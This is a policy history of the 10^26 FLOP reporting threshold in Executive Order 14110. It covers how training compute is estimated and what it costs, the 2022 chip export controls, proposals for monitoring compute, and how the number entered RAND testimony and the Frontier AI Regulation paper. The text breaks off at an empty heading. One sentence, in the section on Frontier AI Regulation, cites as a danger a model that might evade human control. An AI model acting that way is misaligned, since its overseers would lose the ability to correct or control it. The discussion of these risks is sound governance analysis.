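# The 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110: its origins and fate

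## What 10^26 operations means

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the US Commerce Department about any artificial intelligence model they trained with more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and the Commerce Department never finished the regulation that would have made the requirement more lasting. California and New York use the same threshold in their own AI safety laws, according to Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, while the European Union sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

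### FLOP and FLOP per second

The threshold's unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one addition or multiplication. Computers store floating-point numbers as a fixed number of digits and a separate exponent, much like scientific notation, so 0.0314 becomes 314 × 10^-4 (in practice computers work in base 2). The order counts "integer or floating-point operations" (Federal Register, 2023), so arithmetic on whole numbers also goes toward the total. Most AI training currently uses floating-point arithmetic, but Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this could change. If it did, a law that counted only floating-point operations would miss training done with integers.

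FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip or group of chips can do each second. People often confuse it with FLOP, which counts total operations. FLOP is like the reading on an odometer, and FLOP/s is like the reading on a speedometer. Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the example of NVIDIA's A100, an AI chip that runs at up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take around 530,000 such chips running for a week, or one chip running for about 10,000 years.

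The order set its reporting threshold for models as a total, 10^26 operations, and its threshold for computing clusters (many chips joined by fast networking so that they can train one model together) as a speed, 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Sexton compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

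### From a model's size to its training compute

The models at issue are foundation models, which Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes as general models of language, images, speech or other data that support a large variety of tasks. The same foundation model can underlie a chatbot, a translation service and a coding assistant, whereas a model that only reads X-rays is too narrow to count.

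A language model of this kind is, at bottom, a very long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the model receives text in small pieces called tokens (whole words or fragments of words), guesses the next token, and has its parameters nudged so that a better guess becomes more likely. To estimate how much arithmetic this takes, two numbers are enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

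The factor of 6 goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, the model first runs forward to make a prediction. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter. The training software then runs backward through the network to work out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 per parameter. The total is about 6 operations per parameter for every token of training text.

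The estimate leaves out some operations, including those that relate each token to earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because it is a small share of the total in large models. In a benchmark example, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, on a single sequence of 8,192 tokens. The formula gives 1.99 × 10^16, about 8 percent less. This seems close enough for comparison with a threshold that is itself a round power of ten, and researchers have kept using the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still treats it as the standard approximation.

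Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. That would be some 11 trillion words at about 1.4 tokens per word, the ratio in the text that Kaplan and colleagues used. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.79 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. By the same calculation, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens would take almost exactly 10^26 operations. That model would be about two and a half times the size of Meta's, but trained on only slightly more text.

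Older and smaller models fall far short of the threshold. In the table below, the figures for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and DeepMind's Chinchilla come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and those for Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, come from *UberWeb*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
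| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100% |

Since the formula is a product, a developer can use the same amount of compute to train a bigger model or to train on more text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) draws this trade-off directly from the equation. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would reach 10^26 at about 41 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model would need more than 2,000 trillion, nearly 60 times the number used to train Qwen3-8B, which is why small models stay under the threshold even when their developers train them for a very long time.

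Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. For these models, *UberWeb* counts only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 50 billion of them per token counts as a 50-billion-parameter model, and training it on 16.7 trillion tokens would take a twentieth of the threshold. A regulator can therefore tell very little about whether a model has crossed 10^26 from a company's announcement that it has a trillion parameters.

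The formula also covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage. Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions or reasons better. Heim and Koessler, who found no standardized method for measuring training compute, would leave this later training, usually called fine-tuning, out of the total. They put it at around 1 percent of pre-training compute in most cases and 14 percent in the largest typical case they knew of. They add that other companies often fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a regulator who counted fine-tuning would have to keep measuring. The explanatory text of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes all the computation meant to improve a model before its release. Since Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, developers have put far more computing power into the later stages, so the case for ignoring them looks weaker now.

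### Chips, days and dollars

A training run of 10^26 operations is too much work for any one machine. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialized chips in one high-performance cluster, in a data center that draws a lot of power (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The conversion below uses the H100, the NVIDIA chip Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

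An H100 has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations per second, or about 10^15, in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. No training run reaches that peak, because chips sit idle while waiting for data or for one another, and stop when something breaks. Engineers call the share of the peak that goes into useful arithmetic "utilization", and 40 percent is a reasonable assumption for a large, well-run job. At that rate, one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and 10,000 chips do 4 × 10^18. They would need 25 million seconds, or roughly 290 days, to do 10^26 operations, which is about 70 million chip-hours.

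Meta's experience suggests that 40 percent is slightly high. The company trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 16,000 H100s, according to NVIDIA, and reported that the training took 30.84 million chip-hours. The model required 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the chips ran at about 35 percent of peak. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take 81 million chip-hours, compared with 70 million at 40 percent.

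At 40 percent utilization, the run takes about six months on 16,000 chips and about a month on 100,000. The total chip-hours stay the same as long as utilization holds up, which gets harder as clusters grow. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8, a coarser 8-bit format, so a developer who could train entirely in FP8 at the same utilization would need half the chip-hours. The run would still count the same toward the threshold, because each operation counts as one whatever its precision.

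Multiplying chip-hours by an hourly rental price gives their cost. SemiAnalysis publishes an average hourly price for an H100 across the cloud market, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), also from SemiAnalysis, gives separate prices for one-year contracts, which the firm derives from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

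| H100 rental price | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of 70 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Market average, second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $463 million |
| Market average, January 2026 | $2.82 | $197 million |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $119 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $165 million |

A company that wants 10,000 chips for most of a year would presumably sign a contract, so the one-year prices are probably the better guide. At those prices, a run of 10^26 operations on rented H100s would have cost between $120 million and $165 million over the winter of 2025–26. The same run would have cost much more when Biden signed the order, perhaps several hundred million dollars. These figures cover only the final training run, not failed attempts, smaller experiments, data or salaries.

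The cost of performing 10^26 operations has not fallen steadily. Prices for one-year contracts for computing power rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, as demand for AI services exceeded the supply of chips. Over longer periods, better hardware makes a given number of operations cheaper, and Heim and Koessler warn that a fixed threshold will gradually cover companies with fewer resources.

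### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal executive branch. It is not a statute, and it cannot give the president powers that neither the Constitution nor Congress has granted. Orders start by invoking that authority. For example, Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), begins "By the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution and the laws".

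An executive order usually reaches private companies indirectly, through an agency. Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies, relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. It also told the secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. The 10^26 figure applied only until the secretary had defined those conditions. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 similarly gave officials 60 days to define a "covered frontier model", based on the model's abilities in cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

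An agency that wants to bind companies for the long term normally writes a regulation, or rule. Most agencies follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency first publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites written comments from the public. A proposed rule is not binding. After considering the comments, the agency responds to the significant ones, makes any changes, and publishes a final rule with its reasons and an effective date. Rules under the Defense Production Act go through a similar process of publication and comment. The process often takes a year or more, and companies can challenge the final rule in court.

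An executive order rests on the president's authority over the executive branch, so a new president can revoke it on the day of signing a new order, without a vote in Congress or public comment. A final rule has the force of law, and to repeal it an agency generally has to repeat the steps it took to issue it. Revoking an executive order does not automatically repeal a final rule that an agency has already issued under a statute, but in January 2025 the Commerce Department's reporting rule was still only a proposal.

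## How computing power became something to regulate, 2018 to early 2023

Before 2018, policy papers on AI usually mentioned computing power only as one reason the technology had improved. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, cited the White House's 2016 report on AI, which mentioned computers only briefly, alongside big data and better algorithms. Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, thought governments could use computing power to regulate AI. Chips are physical goods from a small number of manufacturers, so officials can monitor them more easily than software and data, which are easy to copy and hard to trace, and users have fewer ways around the rules.

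At the time, companies and institutes were writing ethical principles for AI developers. Hwang expected these principles to become harder to enforce as more people gained access to AI, and proposed adding policy on hardware. The main tools would be export controls, trade policy and government support for domestic chipmaking. These affect who can get chips, regardless of how much computing power a developer used for a particular model.

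Hwang also warned that the opportunity might not last. Researchers were looking for ways to train models on fewer examples, or to reuse what a model had learned on one task for another, and success might reduce the need for computing power. Worries about the supply of chips could speed up that research.

### OpenAI's measurements

In May 2018, two months after Hwang's paper, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the AI company OpenAI published *AI and compute*, an analysis of the training compute behind well-known AI systems. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the two-year doubling rate that Moore's law describes for chips, it would have grown only sevenfold. Most of the growth came from developers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

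Many papers did not give these totals, so Amodei and Hernandez estimated them in one of two ways. If a paper described its model in enough detail, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples used in training. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks, both methods give about 5 × 10^17 operations. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, enough for a trend that spans more than five orders of magnitude.

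The table below compares four of these systems with the later reporting threshold. The AlphaGo Zero figure is the AlexNet figure multiplied by 300,000.

| System | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Runs of this size in 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Recognizing images | 5 × 10^17 | 200 million |
| DeepSpeech2 (2015) | Transcribing speech | 2.6 × 10^19 | 3.8 million |
| Neural Machine Translation (2016) | Translating text | 6.9 × 10^21 | 14,500 |
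| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Playing Go | 1.5 × 10^23 | 670 |

Amodei and Hernandez measured the total computation used to train a single model, rather than the speed of the best chip or the size of the biggest data center, because they thought it was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models were. They counted each addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever its precision. Executive Order 14110 later measured models in much the same way. In 2018, though, OpenAI recommended only that people start addressing safety and malicious use before much more capable systems arrived. A 2019 update added a call for more government funding of academic research.

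People soon disagreed about what the trend meant. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long experiments could keep growing so fast. According to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, research from that year estimated that the growth could last 3.5 to 10 years, depending on spending and the price of computing. Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data, usually taken as a sign that very capable AI was coming sooner, could support the opposite conclusion. If the progress of those six years had taken 300,000 times more compute, each operation had contributed less than people assumed, and progress might slow when budgets ran out.

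### Scaling laws and the AI triad

OpenAI's trend showed that developers were using more compute, but it could not show how much better this made their models. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, whose work is also the source of the factor of 6 in the training-compute formula, published an answer for language models. They trained models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. When developers divided their compute well between a bigger model and more text, the loss followed a power law:

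loss ∝ (training compute)^-0.05

With an exponent this small, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. That return is modest, but it is so regular that a developer could train a few small models, fit a line to their results, and estimate how well a far more expensive model would do before paying for it. Later research at DeepMind changed the shape of the curve, but Sastry and colleagues note that it still found strong returns to scale.

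A lower loss does not show which skills a model will have. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic tests, and that scores rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A government that knew the size of a planned training run could therefore expect a better model without knowing what new skills it would have. This is a reason to ask for test results as well as the amount of compute.

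In 2020, Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained modern AI to people who worked on national security in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. The paper summarizes the subject in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan called data, algorithms and computing power the "AI triad". Computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, and Buchanan used the division to ask which of the three a government could influence.

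Buchanan answered that summer in a Foreign Affairs article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which Majalla reprinted in full. He argued that policymakers talked constantly about data and algorithms, where China did well, and treated computing power as a dull commodity. He cited the 300,000-fold increase in computing power that OpenAI had reported, and noted that GPT-3 used about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. China imported 84 percent of its chips, while Japan, the Netherlands and the United States controlled more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment.

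Hwang had already named export controls as a tool, and Buchanan described how the United States and its allies could use them against China, by restricting sales of chips or of the machines that make them. Buchanan warned that restricting chips might help China's own chip industry by removing Western competition. Controls on the machines looked more promising because those would be harder for China to build itself.

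### The White House and the October 2022 chip controls

Buchanan joined the Biden White House in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he describes a small group of staff who arrived already convinced that computing power was central to AI: himself, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. Several officials behind the later chip controls had overlapped at CSET, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

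Buchanan places the turning point between 2018 and 2020, as the scaling laws took shape. The 2020 paper gave mathematical support to what had been an intuition, and GPT-3 was further evidence that large investments in compute would pay off. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to the group even though it could not yet prove its case to colleagues busy with the pandemic, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. Agencies then spent much of 2021 and 2022 working through the details.

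Buchanan was looking back after three years on a policy that had been partly Buchanan's own idea, and was by then advising Anthropic, an AI company with an interest in the subject. Such accounts tend to make people look more farsighted than they were, but the 2020 article shows that Buchanan held the view and had suggested the policy before entering government. It is harder to tell from one participant's memory how many other officials shared the group's reasoning.

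The Commerce Department issued export controls on October 7, 2022. They barred sales to Chinese organizations of the chips most useful for AI, and restricted the equipment and software China would need to make its own. The ban covered any buyer in China, even for harmless commercial uses, and applied to chips from other countries if their makers used US technology, according to a 2023 commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The rule exempted consumer products such as gaming chips.

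Officials publicly justified the controls by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that these reasons were true, and that the policy made sense even for someone who doubted that AI would become very powerful. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, nevertheless treats the controls as mainly about advanced AI. This seems right about the group's motives, given what Buchanan says they believed in 2021, even though the official case was broader.

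The controls were the first major US policy based on the idea that computing power was the input to control. That idea proved hard to write into a technical rule. The 2022 rule identified restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with a slower connection that kept it outside the rule. In October 2023 the department changed the test and added a limit on performance density, a chip's computing performance relative to its area. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, given another chance, the group would have used the 2023 measure from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, sooner.

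CNAS warned that the rule had another gap, because buyers who could not import restricted chips could still smuggle them or legally rent time on them through a cloud provider. In 2023, researchers tried to close the rental gap by proposing know-your-customer rules, which would require cloud companies to identify customers renting large amounts of computing power. Sastry and colleagues trace the cloud provision in Executive Order 14110 to these proposals.

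### Monitoring development at home

Export controls affected who could buy chips abroad, but an American company could still buy as many as it could afford and train any model it liked without telling anyone. Other researchers were working on ways for governments to find out what such companies were doing.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments set up their own teams and systems to measure AI continuously. Governments already tracked inflation and road traffic, but they mostly learned about AI by consulting experts when an issue arose. Whittlestone and Clark wanted them to test commercial systems regularly for bias and other faults, and to track research progress. As an example, they cited a US standards agency's tests of more than a hundred face recognition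 systems, which found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Such tests happened only once or at long intervals, while companies kept updating their products.

Whittlestone and Clark listed computing power among the things governments should track, along with data, funding and networks of researchers. Governments might detect progress earlier from changes in these inputs than from test scores. Officials could read published papers, as Amodei and Hernandez had done, to estimate how much compute a new capability had taken and which groups could afford that much. Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to demand companies' trade secrets. Officials would generally see what an ordinary customer could see, although companies might share some security information confidentially.

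This arrangement was much lighter than the one the order set up two years later. It depended on companies publishing enough about their models for outsiders to estimate the compute, and companies have since become more secretive. Recent proposals ask for much more. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, calls for developers to report model capabilities, serious incidents and hardware stocks to the government, and for legal protection of employees who raise concerns.

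In 2022 Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues published a much larger dataset of training compute, which the research group Epoch has since maintained. To be included, a system had to learn from data, report experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, such as through historical importance or more than 1,000 citations. Systems from 2020 onward had had less time to collect citations, so the researchers relied on their own judgment for those.

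Over a longer period, training compute grew more slowly than OpenAI had found. It doubled about every 5.6 months between 2010 and March 2023, according to Epoch figures that Sastry and colleagues report. The number of operations a dollar could buy doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from developers spending more on larger computing clusters.

This difference matters when setting a threshold, because the largest training runs grow a hundredfold in less than two years at OpenAI's rate and in a little over three at Epoch's. The dataset also let researchers see which existing models a proposed threshold would cover and estimate how soon new ones would reach it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) still put growth in the largest runs at four to five times a year, close to Epoch's earlier rate, though Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes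 a later slowdown.

All of these estimates relied on what developers chose to publish. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how a government could check for itself. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, designed a system with three parts:

1. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights (the parameters) in the chip's memory, in a form an inspector could retrieve later.
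2. Developers would keep records of each training run, detailed enough to prove that the run they described had produced those weights.
3. Governments would track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could build up a large stock of unmonitored ones.

If the weights on a chip matched no run that the developer had declared, inspectors would know the records were incomplete. They would not have to check every chip, because large training runs use so many. If a tenth of the chips in a data center had taken part in an undeclared run, inspectors who examined 50 at random would have about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9^50) of picking none of those chips. Shavit designed the system to leave consumer devices alone and to keep developers' models and data confidential.

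Parts of the design still needed research, especially on how to prove reliably that a particular training run had produced a particular set of weights. But Shavit had turned a general hope that governments could monitor compute into a list of specific technical problems. The order relied on companies to report their own training runs rather than adopting a system like this.

### Four properties of compute

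On February 14, 2024, three and a half months after Biden signed the order, Sastry and colleagues published the fullest statement of why governments should focus on compute. Their paper came too late to influence the order, which it uses as an example of compute governance already under way, but it gathers arguments that Hwang, Shavit and others had made before. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

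The clusters used for large training runs are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster with 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. Buildings that use this much power need permits and grid connections, and most are visible in satellite images, though some could be underground or inside other industrial sites. Satellite images also can't show whether the computers inside are training a language model or doing something else, so a government would still need information from the operator.

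Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one developer is using a chip at full capacity, nobody else can use it. A published algorithm, by contrast, can be copied almost for free, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

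Computing power is much easier to quantify than researchers' talent. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and the rate at which they exchange data. From these figures they can work out whether a cluster could have completed a training run of a given size in the time available, and so check a developer's claims. Citation counts, one measure of talent, vary between fields and favor older scientists.

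NVIDIA designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments can therefore track or block the chips by dealing with only a few companies, as the export controls do and as Shavit's supply-chain tracking would.

The four properties make compute easier for governments to control than other inputs, but controlling it is useful only if compute matters enough to AI progress. Some researchers at CSET, where Buchanan had worked, doubted that it did. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?* argues that policymakers expect too much of compute as a policy tool. In a CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, more respondents named talent than compute as an important factor in their projects' success. This is a good argument against spending a whole research budget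 on computers, but a weaker one against a rule for the few companies that train the largest models, because most AI researchers never work at that scale.

In early 2023, no US rule required a company to tell the government about a training run because of its size. The numbers in the chip controls described hardware rather than training runs. Shavit's system could have checked whether developers kept to a limit on training, but governments would first have had to agree on one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls Executive Order 14110 the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The figure of 10^26 first appeared in published policy research in July 2023.

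## The number appears in policy proposals, 2023

On July 6, 2023, almost four months before Biden signed the order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold for regulating AI models. It appears to be the first research paper to do so. But a witness had proposed the same figure to Congress two weeks earlier, and that testimony is closer to what the order eventually required.

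### An example in an appendix

A third of the paper's 24 authors had ties to AI companies. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI. Shavit, who had designed the system for checking training runs, contributed as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came from universities such as Cambridge, Harvard and Toronto, from research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, CNAS and the Brookings Institution, and from the law firm Akin Gump. According to a note on the first page, the authors did not necessarily agree with every claim and did not speak for their employers. The paper is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google wanted as companies.

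"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Such a model might, for example, evade human control or help a non-expert make a new biological weapon. The paper proposed that regulators set safety standards and make developers register and report their work, and it considered requiring licenses. Any such law has to specify which models it covers, and the paper held that developers should be able to tell before training whether a model would be covered. But nobody had a reliable way to predict what a planned model would be able to do.

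Anderljung and colleagues discuss this problem in Appendix A.4, where they list several options without a definite recommendation. The simplest is to cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. They like this approach because it is simple and objective. Developers plan expensive training runs carefully, so they would know in advance whether they would cross the threshold. Since compute is expensive, a company that could afford to cross it could probably also afford to comply.

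They also argue that compute is a reasonable proxy for danger. Models trained with more compute tend to have broader and deeper abilities, and a model with broader abilities seems more likely to have a dangerous one. The paper supports the first step with good evidence from research on scaling laws. The second step is an inference. The authors did not think any broadly capable model at the time was dangerous in their sense, so they could not have worked out how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. Their argument supports having a compute threshold, but it gives little reason to prefer 10^26 to, say, 3 × 10^25.

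The number appears a second time in the appendix, for a different purpose. Anderljung and colleagues expected any definition of frontier AI to cover some harmless models, so they suggested exempting all models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, at least at first. They wanted the exemption to be clear so that small companies and academics would not have to worry about rules meant for much larger projects. The regulator would still have to decide which models above the limit were dangerous enough to cover, whereas using 10^26 as a trigger would regulate every foundation model above it.

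A footnote puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP at close to $100 million or more, for the computing alone. Jack Clark of Anthropic later estimated $104 million in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024), and thought that very few companies had spent that much on one training run. Both estimates are well below the several hundred million dollars that the run would have cost at late-2023 market rental prices. Large developers pay less than the market average, and estimates like these often spread the purchase price of the chips over several years, which probably explains much of the gap.

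Anderljung and colleagues see improving algorithms as the main problem for a fixed compute threshold. Developers can get the same abilities from less compute over time, so a model just under the threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous each year. They suggest lowering the threshold by a formula based on how well new models do on standard tests, and compare this to the way some US laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

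Another problem is that one developer could publish a model trained to just below the threshold, and a second could train it further, taking the total above 10^26. The paper suggests some minimal requirements for publishing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. That would have brought the rules down to 10^24 FLOP, a level that several companies had already passed.

The appendix also describes an alternative that avoids choosing a number. Regulators could start from the most capable models that tests had shown to be safe, and regulate only models likely to be more capable than those. The line would move up as regulators learned more. This approach is less crude than a compute threshold but much harder to apply. A new model might use less compute and data than a known safe one but a better algorithm, and the regulator would have to judge whether that made it riskier,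 probably using information that the developer wanted to keep secret.

### RAND's earlier figures

Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government, was the witness who had already used the number. He had been the founding director of CSET and then worked in the Biden White House. Between March and June 2023, he testified to Congress on AI three times, and the proposal became more specific each time.

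In testimony on March 8, Matheny (2023) asked a Senate committee to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and what people used it for. The testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, contained no compute threshold.

Six weeks later, on April 19, Matheny told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Matheny's examples were clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations" and models with more than 100 billion parameters. The executive order that October also relied on the Defense Production Act.

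Then, on June 22, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, made nearly the same proposal to the House science committee. The chip and parameter figures were unchanged, but the figure for training runs was now 10^26 operations, and Matheny no longer specified which law to use. Matheny also said "over 10 to the 26th operations" aloud, according to the official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2024). This testimony contains the earliest known public proposal to regulate AI training at 10^26. RAND's testimony carries a note that it is not a research publication, so *Frontier AI Regulation* can still count as the first research paper to suggest the figure.

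The change from 10^27 to 10^26 was probably less than a tenfold cut, because the two figures may use different units. In the October 2022 chip controls, the Commerce Department multiplied the number of operations a chip could do by the number of bits in each one, so a 16-bit operation counted as 16. By that measure, 10^27 bit operations is about 6.3 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, the usual format for training at the time, or 1.25 × 10^26 at 8 bits. If Matheny was using the department's definition in April, the June figure is roughly the same threshold in a simpler unit, rounded to a power of ten. The testimony includes no explanation of the change, so this is only a likely reading.

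If a law counted bits rather than operations, a developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could do twice as many operations before having to report. The order later counted every operation as one, which removed this incentive to switch.

Matheny's three examples also set the bar at very different levels. At the H100 speeds used earlier, a cluster of 1,000 chips would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would have met the test for trained models even though its training took only 0.3 percent of the compute threshold. A company could therefore have had to report a cluster or a model long before a training run. Matheny offered the figures only as examples, and they don't seem to come from a single calculation.

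At the same hearing, venture capitalist Shahin Farshchi said that the most advanced generative models already cost more than $100 million to train. If that is right, either the threshold was close to the amount of compute companies were already using, or the $100 million estimates for 10^26 FLOP were too low. The second seems more likely, given the rental prices and the estimates of GPT-4's training compute discussed below, although Farshchi may also have included costs beyond the final training run.

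### Responses to the White House

In May 2023, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the national priorities on AI should be. On July 20, CNAS researchers Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) recommended in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* that the government set thresholds for frontier models and track the data centers that could train them.

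CNAS gave a figure only in a note, where it wrote that, as of June 2023, a threshold of about 10^27 bit operations would capture the next generation of foundation models. It expected this to affect only a handful of developers, because training one such model would cost around $100 million. CNAS used the Commerce Department's definition, under which 10^27 bit operations is roughly 6.3 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits. Matheny had given senators the same number, in the same unusual unit, in April. CNAS may have taken it from RAND, or both may have taken it from someone else.

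Fist and colleagues explained how a threshold could help the government find large training runs. Officials would choose a total amount of compute, then work out which data centers could deliver it within a given time or budget. Those data centers would have to meet cybersecurity standards and check the identity of customers who used large amounts of compute. Fist and colleagues thought these checks would affect far fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers. They also suggested using FLOP for models and FLOP/s for computing hardware, as the order later did in its two thresholds.

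Beyond reporting, they wanted Congress to create a frontier AI regulator that would license the release of these models, and ideally their training too. They thought the simplest system would require developers to get a license before using more than a certain amount of compute in one training run. They accepted that compute would always be an imperfect measure of danger, so they also wanted regulators to test each model and assess its risks.

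*Frontier AI Regulation* suggested lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, while the CNAS response suggested slowly raising the threshold for a license as AI advanced and safety measures got better, to avoid holding back smaller companies. Both arguments make sense, because algorithms, chip prices and defenses all change at the same time. Tim Fist worked on both documents, so this was more an unsettled question among the people proposing thresholds than a dispute between two camps.

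The Centre for the Governance of AI answered the same White House request. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues said that frontier developers should have to report training runs "above a certain threshold", but their summary doesn't specify the level. They described their approach as "more compute, more responsibility", and also wanted identity checks on very large purchases of compute and more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the chip controls.

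Schuett and Anderljung also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, so the number of documents overstates how many people had reached the idea independently. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found many papers on trends in training compute but could cite only four that proposed using it as a regulatory threshold, and two of those came out after the order.

### Alstott's six recommendations

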